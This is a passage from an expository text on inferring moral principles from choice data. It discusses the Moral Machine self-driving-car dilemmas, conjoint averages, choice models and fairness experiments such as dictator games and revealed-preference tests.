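In their reply, Awad and colleagues objected that the first two options mentioned killing and the third did not, which made the third superficially more attractive. They pointed out that "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe the same policy as the third option. Bigman and Gray had partly anticipated this objection. In their second study, with 843 Americans, the third option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Support for equal treatment was still 92.6% for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for status, though 53.1% now wanted the car to spare people who obeyed the law over those who broke it. Awad and colleagues noted that on half of the questions, support for equality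 was between 16 and 27 percentage points lower than in the first study.

So the wording matters, but it cannot explain the result for gender, where support fell by only about five points. A third study also avoids the problem, because it did not offer equality as an answer. Its 993 participants chose which of two cars to allow on the road. One used only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, and the other also used age, gender and status. Most participants (89.9%) chose the first car.

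Awad and colleagues also measured preferences without forcing a choice. After their 13 decisions, visitors could set a slider for each factor to show how much it should count. The age slider had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and visitors who wanted to treat them equally could leave it in the middle. At least one slider was moved by 585,531 visitors. The most common position was the middle for gender, fitness, passengers against pedestrians, and swerving, which were the four weakest preferences in the main data. It was clearly not the middle for species, number, age and legality. The two methods clearly differed only on social status, where visitors had favoured high-status characters in the accidents but put the slider in the middle. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices had revealed a bias that people would not want anyone to act on.

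The sliders have a weakness too, because each one started at an estimate of the visitor's preference based on the choices they had just made. Anyone who left it there appeared to confirm the result from the accident scenarios. Awad and colleagues found the same pattern when they counted only sliders that people had moved, which reduces this problem. But the starting position may still have influenced people who moved a slider from a strong preference to a milder one, and there was no text explaining that the middle meant equal treatment.

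The two sides agree more than their exchange suggests, because in both data sets equal treatment was the most common answer for gender, fitness and status when people could give it. Their main conflict is over age. Awad and colleagues argue that visitors who wanted cars to ignore age could have ignored it themselves, by deciding each accident on some other feature, and that the effect of age would then have disappeared. If 80% of visitors had ignored age, in line with the survey, and the other 20% had always spared the younger group, the effect would have been 0.20. The actual effect was 0.49, so fewer than 80% of visitors ignored age.

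Either visitors to the website had different views from the survey participants, or many people who say that a car should ignore age do not ignore it when they have to choose which group to save. The second explanation seems plausible, because a person can want cars not to discriminate and still save the child when no neutral option exists. Researchers could distinguish between the explanations by giving the same people both tasks in random order, with a clearly labelled middle option. Until then, forced choices are decent evidence about which features change people's decisions, but poor evidence that people want a rule based on those features. Germany's ban on using age may therefore be less unpopular than the Moral Machine's results alone suggest.

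### When the average points against the majority

An AMCE can also mislead when everyone answers exactly as they think. Consider an invented experiment with two groups of people in the path of a car. Each group is either young or old and either large or small, and the experimenter tosses a separate coin for each feature of each group. All participants would rather save a large group than a small one, but they differ in what they look at first:

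- 60% put number first. If the two groups are the same size, they spare the young.
- 40% put age first and spare the old. If the two groups are the same age, they spare the larger one.

If the groups match on both features, everyone tosses a coin.

When one group is young, the other group differs in size half the time. Participants who put number first then choose by size, so the young group survives in half of those cases. When the sizes are equal, these participants always spare a young group over an old one, and a young group has an even chance against another young one, so it survives in 75% of those cases. Its overall probability of survival is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.625. The same reasoning gives 0.375 for an old group, so the effect of youth is +0.25.

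Participants who put age first always spare an old group over a young one, and they spare a young group half the time when the other group is also young. A young group's average survival rate is therefore 0.25, compared with 0.75 for an old group, so the effect of being young is −0.50.

| Participants | Young groups spared | Old groups spared | Effect of youth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number first (60%) | 62.5% | 37.5% | +0.25 |
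| Age first (40%) | 25% | 75% | −0.50 |
| Everyone | 47.5% | 52.5% | −0.05 |

The AMCE is 0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × (−0.50) = −0.05. A researcher who took the negative sign to show what most people prefer would report that they prefer to spare the old, although 60% would spare the young if the groups were the same size. The minority affects the average more because its members choose by age whenever the ages differ, while the majority chooses by age only when the groups are also the same size.

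Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, proved that such reversals can happen even if every participant is rational. They were criticising political scientists who treat AMCEs as majority preferences. Imai (2020), in *Conjoint Controversy*, reproduces their example of five voters choosing between candidates. Three voters care mostly about party but would pick a man over a woman of the same party, and two care mostly about gender and prefer women. The AMCE of being a man is −1/15, although most of the voters prefer a man to a woman of the same party.

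The AMCE's defenders, including the three political scientists who introduced it, do not dispute the mathematics. They correctly interpret the AMCE as an average difference in vote share. In the invented experiment, a young group gets five percentage points fewer votes on average than an old one. Such a difference is useful to a party choosing a candidate, because a voter who cares a lot about gender will be swayed by it more often than one who uses it only to break ties. According to Imai, the two sides agree about what an AMCE is and disagree only about whether it is the right quantity for studying elections, which he thinks depends on the application.

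I think the critics have the better case when the goal is to extract a moral principle. "People think the young should come first" sounds like a claim about how many people hold a view, and a vote share alone cannot support it. The AMCE also doesn't measure strength of conviction in the ordinary sense. It reflects how often a feature decides a choice, which depends on what else varies in the experiment. If the experimenter made the two groups equal in size and always put young against old, the same participants would produce an effect of +0.20, because 60% would spare the young and 40% the old.

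That is roughly how the Moral Machine tested age, so differences in number cannot have reversed its result. The size of the effect also sets a minimum on the share of visitors who favoured the young. A visitor who always spares the younger group has a personal effect of 1, and a visitor who does not favour the young has an effect of 0 or less. The average can reach 0.49 only if at least 49% of visitors favoured the young, weighting each visitor by the number of choices they made. Abramson and colleagues provide a general method for calculating such limits, and also describe conditions under which the AMCE and the majority must agree. The limits are of little use for weak effects. An effect of 0.06 for staying on course guarantees only that at least 6% of visitors favoured it.

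A feature can also have a small effect even when most people agree on it. Gender ranked seventh of nine in the Moral Machine, but 87.7% of participants in Bigman and Gray's forced choice saved the women. The tasks and samples differed, but we would expect these results if most people use gender only to break ties. Voters seem to do something similar. *Lexicographic Preferences in Candidate Choice* reports that a candidate's gender has a larger effect when both candidates belong to the same party.

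Researchers have begun to include this warning in their reports. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), a conjoint study of hiring, states that its AMCEs are not majority preferences and could even have the opposite sign. Hainmueller, who co-invented the AMCE, has since helped develop a way to estimate how many people favour a feature. In *Learning Preferences from Conjoint Data*, Acharya, Hainmueller and Xu (2026) reanalysed an experiment in which 1,191 people each saw three pairs of political candidates and chose one candidate from each pair. The average effect of gender was close to zero, yet they estimate that 83% of respondents preferred women, other things being equal. Describing a candidate as empathetic also had almost no average effect, but in that case they estimate that 49% were in favour and 51% against.

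Three choices per person are far too few to observe these preferences directly, so Acharya and colleagues fitted a model that predicts each respondent's feature weights from 15 characteristics, such as age, education and party. Two respondents who match on all 15 get practically the same weights, whatever they actually chose. The accuracy of the 83% figure therefore depends on the accuracy of the model.

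## Fitting models whose weights are read as principles

An AMCE averages over a set of scenarios, so it does little to predict what people will choose in any one of them. To predict individual choices, researchers fit a choice model, a formula that gives each option a value based on its features and converts the difference in values into a probability of choice. Maria's kidney decisions followed the simplest version, in which she always chose the patient with the higher value. Real participants are less consistent than Maria and disagree with one another, so most models assume only that people choose the higher-valued option more often.

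In accidents like those of the Moral Machine, the value of saving a group is usually a weighted sum:

*v* = (*w*₁ × *x*₁) + (*w*₂ × *x*₂) + …

Each *x* describes one feature of the group, such as how many children are in it or whether it is crossing illegally (1 if so, 0 if not), and each *w* is that feature's weight. The softmax rule then converts the values of groups A and B into a probability:

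P(save A) = exp(*v*A) / (exp(*v*A) + exp(*v*B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*v*A − *v*B)))

Each group's chance of being chosen depends only on the difference in value between the groups. If the values are equal, each group has a 50% chance. A lead of 1 gives group A a 73% chance, a lead of 2 gives it 88%, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. To fit the model, a computer searches for the weights that make people's answers most probable.

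The weights have no unit of their own, so if participants kept the same priorities but answered more carelessly, all the weights would shrink together. Disagreement has a similar effect when researchers fit a single set of weights to a crowd. A prediction that 73% of answers will favor one option fits equally well whether each person chooses that option 73% of the time or 73% of people always choose it and the rest never do.

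In an invented example, a car is heading for a person who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve and hit a dog instead. The score for saving the person starts at 1.0, the value of a human over a dog. It loses 0.5 because the car must swerve and 0.8 because the person is crossing illegally. The total is 1.0 − 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, which the model converts to a 43% probability of saving the person.

Adding a rule worth 1.2 that favours the human side whenever a choice sets humans against animals raises the lead to 0.9 and the probability to 71%. Raising the value of a human from 1.0 to 2.2 would have the same effect in this case, but character weights are added for each character, while the rule counts only once. With five people against five dogs, the rule would still add 1.2, but the higher human value would add 6.0.

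### Eight answers from each person

Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, fitted a model of this kind to Moral Machine data and called its weights "moral principles". They took the idea from a theory of how children learn morality, which Kleiman-Weiner, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2017) proposed in *Learning a commonsense moral theory*. Children mostly see particular adults making particular decisions, yet they form views about people they have never met. In this theory, a child infers from the decisions how much weight the adults give to a few abstract principles, such as favouring relatives, and can then apply those weights to new cases.

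Kim and colleagues first described each outcome by 24 numbers, which counted the survivors of each character type and recorded details such as crossing on red. They then used a table of zeros and ones to convert these numbers into 18 abstract features. A female doctor, for example, counts once towards "female" and once towards "doctor". The model therefore has fewer weights to learn, and what it learns about "old" from old men also applies to old women.

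Eighteen weights are still far too many to estimate from the 13 answers in one session. Kim and colleagues therefore treated each person as a member of a group, such as a country. They assumed that each person's weights come from a multivariate normal distribution, which describes the average weight for each feature, how much people differ on it, and how the weights are correlated. If people who put a high weight on babies also tend to put a high weight on pregnant women, then someone who keeps saving babies will get a higher estimate for both. If a person's answers barely test a feature, the estimate of its weight stays close to the group's average. The model estimates the group's distribution and everyone's weights at the same time.

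To test it, Kim and colleagues drew respondents from a pool of 10,000 people who had completed a session. They fitted the model to each person's first eight answers and predicted the other five, for samples of between 4 and 128 people. They measured held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions among choices not used to fit the model, and compared the full model with three simpler ones:

- one set of character weights shared by everybody
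- one set of abstract feature weights shared by everybody
- separate feature weights for each person, with no group to link them

The full model became more accurate as the sample grew. The third model did not, because it could not use what it learned about one person to improve its estimates for another. This difference is good evidence that other people's answers help predict what a person will choose next. But the five test answers came from the same session as the first eight and involved the same sort of pictures, so the test provides little evidence about how stable a person's weights are from week to week or across different kinds of problems.

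Kim and colleagues also examined how long 1,727 American respondents took to decide. People were slower on scenarios where the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%. The response times were not used to fit the model, so this match supports the interpretation that a choice is hard when the options differ little in value. It is much weaker evidence for the particular weights, because any model with accurate probabilities should show the same pattern.

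The weights also depend on the assumptions the researcher builds into the model. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, refitted the model to data from a German virtual-reality driving simulator, in which participants had to steer into one of two lanes with people in them. The refitted model predicted 82% of the held-out choices. Accuracy improved when Sivill relaxed an assumption that Kim and colleagues had made before seeing any data, that people's weights lie close to their group's average. When each person gives only a few answers, such an assumption can noticeably change the weights.

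Sivill then tried the model on 20 more varied dilemmas, about subjects ranging from coma patients to bear attacks. These don't share a fixed set of characters, so Sivill had to decide which abstract features they contain. A model of this type can only estimate weights for the features it is given. Accuracy rose with the number of features up to seven and fell after that, and with eleven the computation did not converge.

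### Which errors are worth explaining

Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, developed a method for finding features that nobody had thought of. They used 15.2 million Moral Machine decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians, and started with three choice models. The "utilitarian" model has a weight for each of the 20 characters. The name is loose, since the model can value an executive above a homeless person. The "deontological" model has only two rules, which penalise a group if the car must swerve to save it or if the group is crossing illegally. The "hybrid" model has all 22 weights.

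They also trained a neural network, a flexible formula with over 3,000 adjustable numbers, on the same information. It can pick up patterns that nobody specified, but its numbers have no obvious meaning. It did worse than the choice models in small samples but overtook them with enough data, which meant people's answers contained patterns that the hybrid model didn't capture.

The traditional way to find such regularities is to list the scenarios where the model's predictions are furthest from the data and look for a pattern. In a very large dataset, this mostly turns up bad data. The hybrid model's largest error concerned a car heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. Of 649 responses, 99.4% were to kill the people, whereas the model had predicted 11.5%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in all of them between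 11.3% and 25.5% chose to kill the people. Sampling error cannot explain the difference, since with 649 independent responses it would be only a percentage point or two. Perhaps a few visitors, or a computer program, submitted the same answer repeatedly. Whatever the cause, revising the model to fit this case would make it worse.

The mathematics is short. Let *f* be the true share of people who would choose one side in a given dilemma, *y* the observed share and *g* the choice model's prediction. If *y* equals *f* plus random noise with variance σ², then on average

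(*y* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + σ²

The first term on the right is the model's real error, and the second is noise that does not depend on the model. The more dilemmas there are, the more extreme the largest noise value will be, so the top of the list fills up with noise.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the choice model with the neural network's prediction, *h*, instead of with the data. The network learns from millions of answers to other dilemmas, so one corrupted dilemma hardly affects it. The average squared gap is now

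(*h* − *g*)² = (*f* − *g*)² + 2(*f* − *g*)(*h* − *f*) + (*h* − *f*)²

Comparing with the network is better when the last two terms add up, on average, to less than the noise:

2(*f* − *g*)(*h* − *f*) + (*h* − *f*)² < σ²

Suppose that 30% of people would really save the left side in some dilemma, but the data show 10%, the choice model predicts 50%, and the network predicts 33%. The model's real error is 20 points. Comparing the model with the data gives an error of 40 points, while comparing it with the network gives 17, which is much closer to the real error.

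Satisfying the inequality doesn't guarantee that the comparison will reveal the choice model's errors. If the network made the same errors as the choice model, *h* would equal *g* and the left side would be −(*f* − *g*)², which is never positive. The inequality would then hold whenever there was any noise, but the comparison would reveal no errors. Researchers can't check the inequality directly because *f* is unknown. Agrawal and colleagues instead waited until the network predicted held-out choices better than the choice model did, which also makes it unlikely that the network merely reproduces the model's errors.

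The method is called scientific regret minimization because it focuses on the errors a researcher should regret, those a better model could have avoided.

### Four rounds of added rules

*Using Machine Learning to Guide Cognitive Modeling* (2019), a preliminary paper by Agrawal and colleagues, lists the cases where the hybrid model and the network differed most. The top cases resemble the invented example above. In one, a car is heading for a pregnant woman who is crossing illegally, and it can swerve and hit a cat that is crossing legally. 78% of respondents saved the woman. The network predicted 80%, but the hybrid model predicted 41% because the penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally outweighed the difference in value between the woman and the cat. In another group of cases, which set the old against the young, the hybrid model underestimated how often people would save a child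 who was crossing illegally.

In the first round, the researchers added a rule for humans against animals and one for young against old. They recognised these as two of the six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into its accidents, and added the other four as well. That was sensible, but it means that they derived only two of the six new rules from the errors and the rest from their knowledge of the website's design.

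The second round added finer contrasts, such as doctors or pregnant women against other people, and divided age into several comparisons. The third and fourth rounds added combinations of these contrasts with swerving and crossing illegally. For instance, a weight could apply only when the car was heading for humans who were crossing illegally, with animals on the other side.

Agrawal and colleagues fitted every model to about 80% of the dilemmas and tested it on the rest:

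| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Deontological (2 weights) | 63.0% |
| Utilitarian (20 weights) | 71.9% |
| Hybrid (22 weights) | 75.6% |
| Round 1: six contrasts | 76.0% |
| Round 2: finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| Round 3: two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| Round 4: three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Empirical upper bound | 80.4% |

None of these models uses information about who is answering, so if people split 60 to 40 over a dilemma, the best possible prediction is right 60% of the time. Agrawal and colleagues estimated the ceiling on accuracy at 80.4% by counting how often the majority answer to each dilemma matched people's individual answers. But they used the same answers to determine the majority, so a dilemma that only one person had seen would score 100%. The true ceiling must be below 80.4%, and the final model is closer to it than the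 table suggests.

The final choice model matches the network's accuracy, and Agrawal and colleagues describe it as entirely interpretable. However, it has 211 weights, and the 189 it adds to the hybrid model's 22 raised accuracy by 1.2 percentage points. Most of the predictive success came from the character weights and the two simplest rules. The 1.2-point gain is an average, and the improvement was large in particular kinds of dilemma, such as humans against animals, where the hybrid model often mispredicted the majority's choice.

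For comparison, Agrawal and colleagues tried a more mechanical search. They started with 1,562 features, including all two-way and three-way combinations of the original ones, and repeatedly discarded those whose weights could plausibly be zero. After 14 passes, 181 features remained and accuracy was 75.8%. The first round of their own method, which relied on studying the model's errors, had reached 76.0% with only 28 features. Their method needed fewer features because a person can easily think of a feature like "all the humans are on one side", which an algorithm has to build from an enormous combination of separate characters.

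With so many weights, reading any one of them alone can be very misleading. In the final model, the human-over-animal rule and its combinations now account for almost the entire preference for humans. The separate weights for a man (0.339) and a dog (0.333) are therefore close enough to look like near indifference. The table adds up the published weights for a car heading towards a man or a criminal, with a dog on the other side and no traffic light.

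| | Man against dog | Criminal against dog |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in character weights | +0.006 | −0.426 |
| Car must swerve to save the human | −0.427 | −0.427 |
| Human-over-animal rule | +1.862 | +1.862 |
| Correction for criminals | 0 | −1.154 |
| **Total** | **+1.441** | **−0.145** |
| Predicted to save the human | 81% | 46% |
| Actually saved the human | 79% | 44% |

Agrawal and colleagues had to add the correction for criminals because a rule favouring humans over animals made the model predict too often that people would save criminals from the car.

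The slowest part of the method is finding patterns among the errors. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) call this the "method of staring". They gave the job to a language model. A second AI model, trained on many psychology experiments, identified predictable choices that the current formula got wrong, and the language model rewrote the formula to fit them. Within five rounds, the language model's best formula for how people choose between products matched the second model's predictions.

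*Automating the science of mind using agent-driven theory discovery and experimentation* (2026) describes AI agents that also run new experiments on human participants. The agents' formulas fitted the participants' behaviour significantly better than the established theories they started from, but two of the winning formulas were much more complex than those theories. Neither project studied moral choices. If such systems take over the search for moral principles, they will probably produce accurate formulas easily but have more trouble finding one short enough for a person to recognise as a principle.

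### Three follow-up experiments

A pattern found by searching through data may be peculiar to that data. Agrawal and colleagues therefore picked three patterns, published their predictions in advance and tested them on new participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They planned for 1,956 participants after excluding anyone who failed attention checks.

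The first experiment tested whether people give criminals less protection than other humans. Participants chose whether to save a dog or one of four people: a criminal, a homeless man, an old man or an ordinary man. They saved the criminal 9 to 24 percentage points less often than the other three people, and all 18 comparisons were statistically significant. When the car was heading for the human and there was no traffic light, 68% saved the criminal, compared with 84% for the homeless man and 85% for the ordinary man.

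Agrawal and colleagues call this "criminal dehumanization". They argue that the character weight already captures any wish to punish criminals or any belief that they are less useful to society, so the additional penalty criminals receive when weighed against animals must mean that people deny them a protection they give other humans. But the new participants saved the criminal over the dog 63% to 78% of the time, depending on the version of the scenario. In the fitted model, the correction cancels only about 60% of the human-over-animal rule when the car is heading for the criminal. People therefore seem to give criminals much less of this protection than other humans, but still some.

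The second experiment was about children who cross illegally. Suppose people must choose between a girl and an old woman, and an adult woman then joins each side. In a weighted sum, the two added women cancel out, so people's choices should not change. This was roughly true on the Moral Machine when the children were crossing legally. But when a boy was crossing illegally in front of the car, 64% saved him instead of an old man, and only 52% did so when each of them had an adult with them. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that people excuse children for breaking a rule they may not understand, but not when an adult is there who should know better.

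They predicted that an extra adult would matter in the four comparisons with illegal crossing and not in the other eight. Three of the four differences were significant and seven of the eight were not, but the supplement's table of results shows the reverse of the predicted direction. As labelled, 71% saved the boy's side with an adult present and 64% without one. The column headings may be the wrong way round, since swapping them would make the results match both the text and the original data. We can't settle this with the significance test, because it detects a difference in either direction. The data are online, so anyone could check, but until someone does, this is the least secure of the three findings.

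The third experiment used crossings without a traffic light, so participants could not tell who was crossing illegally. When the car was heading for a woman, with a man on the other side, participants saved her 55% of the time, close to the 50% average of the rates for legal and illegal crossing. When the car was heading for the man, they saved him 14% of the time, well below the corresponding average of 25%. The same happened with athletes and large people, and all eight predictions held. Participants apparently gave the benefit of the doubt to the character they already preferred. Agrawal and colleagues conjecture that people assume the less favoured person was crossing illegally because this makes the decision easier to justify.

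These experiments confirm patterns in how people answer, at least in the first and third cases. They are weaker evidence for the explanations of those patterns, because nobody asked participants whether they thought the child was innocent or the man was to blame.

### A transformer trained on the same dilemmas

In *Building Interpretable Models for Moral Decision-Making*, Goel, Das and Chopra (2026) trained a small transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, on Moral Machine decisions. The model has two layers and about 104,000 adjustable numbers, and it correctly predicted 77% of choices in scenarios it had not seen.

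That is practically the same as the 2019 choice model's 76.8%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Goel and colleagues used only data from visitors who had completed the survey and split it differently. They did not fit a simple choice model to the same data, so there is no evidence that the transformer's added complexity improves the predictions.

To find out what the transformer had learned, they generated 20,000 artificial scenarios and measured how each character's presence changed its probability of saving a group, allowing for the size of both groups. A pregnant woman raised the probability by 0.12, a baby in a stroller by 0.11, a girl by 0.09 and a boy by 0.08. A criminal lowered it by 0.10, an old woman by 0.06, a cat by 0.05 and a homeless person by 0.04.

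Goel and colleagues correctly call these causal effects, but the effects are on the transformer's output, so they are only indirect evidence about people. They also depend on the mix of artificial scenarios, just as an AMCE depends on the mix of real ones. Most of the ranking was already familiar from the Moral Machine's own analysis. One difference is that the criminal now ranks below the cat. This does not establish that people value cats more than criminals, because the effects are averaged over mixed groups and do not come from direct choices between a criminal and a cat.

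Goel and colleagues also extracted a single weight for each character from the transformer and scored each side of real scenarios by adding up the weights. The higher score matched the transformer's choice 92.1% of the time, compared with 77.7% for a rule that always gave the more common answer. A weighted sum of characters therefore captures most of what the transformer does, so the neural network is in effect a more complicated version of the utilitarian model.

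Access to the transformer's internal workings could still be useful if it revealed where each preference comes from. Goel and colleagues report that the preference against criminals arises mainly in the first layer and the preference for humans over animals mainly in the second, but their measure is a correlation between the network's internal activity and its decisions. They also searched for neurons that compute the overall score and found 45. Switching these off reduced agreement with the weighted sum only from 92.1% to 90.8%. The transformer apparently spreads the calculation over many other parts, which makes it hard to remove one preference cleanly.

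### When a weight is a principle and when it is a bias

Kim and colleagues call their weights moral principles, and Agrawal and colleagues describe their added rules as deontological principles. Goel and colleagues find many of the same preferences in data from the same website and call them biases. They suggest that engineers could alter the transformer to weaken the bias against criminals.

The fitting procedure cannot show whether a weight reflects a moral principle, because it treats the penalties for being a criminal, crossing illegally and being fat alike, as numbers that improve its predictions. A negative weight for criminals could come from a belief that wrongdoers deserve less protection, a guess that they will harm others in future, or contempt. Someone might defend the first two reasons in public. The scenarios don't specify the crime, so participants who cared about what criminals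 deserve or how dangerous they might be would have had to imagine most of the relevant facts.

A reasonable test is whether people would accept the rule if they saw it written down, which is close to Rawls's requirement that a principle survive criticism in open discussion. Some weights in a model can pass this test while others fail. Most of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to ignore fitness, so a weight on fitness looks like a bias by their own standards. A small majority still wanted cars to favour people who obeyed the law, so the penalty for crossing illegally is more plausibly a principle. Researchers could ask the same question about criminals, but they should ask it separately from the question about crossing illegally, because a person can think that someone who crosses on red has accepted a risk without thinking the same of a thief who crosses on green.

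Sivill's reanalysis gives some reason to think such questions would be informative. The participants in the driving simulator had also rated their agreement with general statements such as "Protecting oneself should have priority over protecting others". Sivill changed the model so that its starting estimate of each person's weights was halfway between the group's average and that person's own ratings. Held-out accuracy rose from 82% to 85.5%, although the gain varied a lot depending on which choices were held out. For some people at least, the principles they state seem to help predict what they choose. But the participants rated the statements after driving, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

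## Inferring fairness and harm principles from choices with real stakes

Visitors to the Moral Machine could spare a child without giving anything up. Economists usually study choices in which being fair or kind costs the participant money. That cost gives the weights in a model fitted to these choices a unit, which they lack when the choices are hypothetical. If Anna will give up at most 50 cents so that a stranger gets a dollar, then a dollar for the stranger is worth half as much to her as a dollar of her own.

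The simplest experiment of this kind is the dictator game. One participant, the dictator, receives some money and decides how much to pass to an anonymous stranger, who has no say. A purely selfish dictator would pass nothing, but dictators typically pass between a fifth and a quarter of the money.

In the standard dictator game, giving the other person a dollar costs the giver a dollar. Andreoni and Miller (2002), in *Giving According to GARP*, varied this price by asking 176 economics students to divide tokens that were worth different amounts to the two people. In one task, each of 40 tokens was worth one point (10 cents) if the student kept it and three points if the student passed it on. In another, the values were reversed. Each student did eight or eleven of these tasks, and the experimenters carried out one of them at random, so any choice could determine what the two people were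 paid.

Varying how much a token is worth when kept or passed distinguishes rules that can lead to the same choice in a single split. When passing triples a token's value, a selfish student keeps all 40 tokens, one who wants equal payoffs passes 10 (so each person gets 30 points), and one who wants the largest total passes all 40. When keeping triples the value, the student who wants the largest total keeps everything, as the selfish student does.

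### A test of consistency

Before looking for a rule, Andreoni and Miller used the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP) to check whether each student's choices could come from any stable preference. If someone picks option A when B was also within their budget, the choice reveals that they like A at least as much as B. If they also pick B when they could have had C, the two choices together imply that they like A at least as much as C. GARP requires that if a chain of any length leads from one option to another, the person never picks the second when they could have had the first with some of the budget left over.

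Two of the actual tasks, with invented answers from a student called Lena, illustrate a violation. She has 60 tokens in each task.

| | Task 1: a token is worth 2 points kept, 1 passed | Task 2: a token is worth 1 point kept, 2 passed |
|---|---|---|
| Lena picks | 20 points for her, 50 for the stranger | 50 points for her, 20 for the stranger |
| She could have picked | 80 for her, 20 for the stranger | 20 for her, 80 for the stranger |

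In task 1 Lena chose 20 for herself and 50 for the stranger over 80 and 20. Since 80 and 20 is better for her than 50 and 20 and no worse for the stranger, she must prefer 20 and 50 to 50 and 20. In task 2 she chose 50 and 20 over 20 and 80, which is at least as good as 20 and 50 unless she minds the stranger having more. So she must also like 50 and 20 at least as much as 20 and 50, which contradicts her first choice. Either choice would be fine alone, but together they mean that Lena is generous when giving is expensive and stingy when it is cheap, and no fixed weighting of the two people's money produces that pattern.

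Only 18 of the 176 students violated GARP or one of two related axioms, and for 14 of them a tiny change in their choices would have removed the violation. By Andreoni and Miller's threshold, three students failed, so over 98% passed. Simulated students who chose at random usually failed, 78% of them on the eight-task version and 95% on the eleven-task version.

Passing the test shows that a student ranks outcomes consistently, but not that the ranking is moral. The 23% of students who always kept everything passed perfectly. Another 14% always made the payoffs equal, and 6% always gave the tokens to whoever would get more from them. The remaining 57% did not follow any of these rules exactly. After Andreoni and Miller assigned each of them to the nearest rule, 47% of all students were classed as selfish, 30% as equalising payoffs and 22% as maximising the combined payoff.

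Even when one principle fits a student's choices perfectly, another may fit them just as well. A student who always equalises might think that inequality is bad, or might want to help whichever person has less. Both principles lead to the same division in every token task. In the last session, Andreoni and Miller gave 34 students a further task that can distinguish between them. The split of points was fixed, for instance at 10 for the student and 130 for the stranger, and the student chose how much each point was worth, from 0 to 10 cents. Anyone who wants to help the person with less should choose 10 cents, because any lower value gives both people less money. Eight students chose a lower value at least once, mostly when the stranger was getting more than they were, so some people will give up money to reduce an inequality that puts them behind.

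### Weighing another person's payoff

A utility function can describe these attitudes with a few numbers. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, used one in which the weight on the other person's money depends on who has more:

*U* = (1 − *w*) × own payoff + *w* × other's payoff

The weight *w* can differ depending on whether the chooser is ahead or behind. A selfish person has a *w* of zero in both cases, while a person who resents being behind has a negative *w* in that case.

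They recruited Swiss university students, who each made 117 choices between two payoff pairs and repeated them three months later. The analysis excludes 14 students whose answers were too erratic to fit, leaving 160. A hundred points were worth one Swiss franc. In one choice, a student could take 1,010 points and leave the other person 190, or take 730 and leave 470. The second option gives the student 280 fewer points and the other person 280 more, so the first option's advantage in utility is 280 × (1 − *w*) − 280 × *w*, or 280 × (1 − 2*w*). This is about 21 with a weight of 0.463 and about 207 with 0.130. The softmax rule converts the advantage into a probability.

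Bruhin and colleagues assumed only that the students fell into a small number of types, without specifying those types in advance. They used a computer to find the weights and the size of each type that made the students' answers most probable. Three types sorted the students most cleanly. The table shows each type's weights from the first session and the probability they imply for the choice above.

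| Type | Share of students | Weight when ahead | Weight when behind | Gives up the 280 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly altruistic | 40.5% | 0.463 | 0.159 | 41% |
| Moderately altruistic | 47.4% | 0.130 | 0.065 | under 1% |
| Averse to being behind | 12.1% | −0.147 (not clearly different from 0) | −0.437 | 5% |

A weight of *w* means that the person will pay up to *w*/(1 − *w*) to give the other person one more unit. Strong altruists would therefore pay up to 86 cents to give someone a dollar when ahead, and moderate altruists up to 15 cents. The third type would pay about 30 cents to take a dollar away from someone who has more. (The 2018 text gives 78 cents for this, but that does not follow from its own formula.)

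The model also has a term for how the other person has behaved. In one version of the choice above, the other person could have imposed a nearly equal split but let the student choose instead. Students rated this as very kind. Among strong altruists, this kindness raises the weight by 0.151, to 0.614, and the predicted probability of giving up the 280 points rises from 41% to 76%.

No selfish type emerged, whereas Andreoni and Miller found that nearly a quarter of their students were perfectly selfish. The prices probably explain much of this difference, because such studies count people as selfish if they give nothing at the prices offered. In Andreoni and Miller's token tasks, giving someone a dollar never cost less than 25 cents, so a moderate altruist who would pay at most 15 cents would have kept everything and been counted as selfish.

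After three months, 76% of the students still belonged to the same type, but only nine of the 19 who had been averse to being behind did. The types also helped predict behaviour in a different game, in which students entrusted with money could return some of it at a cost. Personality and demographic data explained 6% of the variation in what students did. Adding predictions based on the three types raised this to 35%, and predictions using weights fitted separately to each student did no better. The model predicted that students averse to being behind would never return money, but many of them did when it was fairly cheap. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that an act of trust is such an obvious kindness that it changes how these students respond.

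### Three ideas of a fair share

When the experimenter provides the money, most people would probably call an equal split fair. People disagree more when the participants have produced the money themselves. In *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals*, Cappelen, Hole and colleagues (2007) gave 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school 300 kroner each, worth about 50 dollars at the time. Each student chose how much to invest in each of two games. A random draw determined whether a student's investments doubled or quadrupled. In each game, two students were then paired, and each proposed how to divide what they had produced together.

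Suppose Ida invests 200 kroner, which quadruple to 800, and Jonas invests 100, which double to 200. They have 1,000 kroner to divide.

| Fairness ideal | Rule | Ida | Jonas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | equal shares | 500 | 500 |
| Liberal egalitarian | shares in proportion to investment | 667 | 333 |
| Libertarian | each keeps what they produced | 800 | 200 |

Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices but not for the random draw. Here, investment stands in for effort outside the laboratory.

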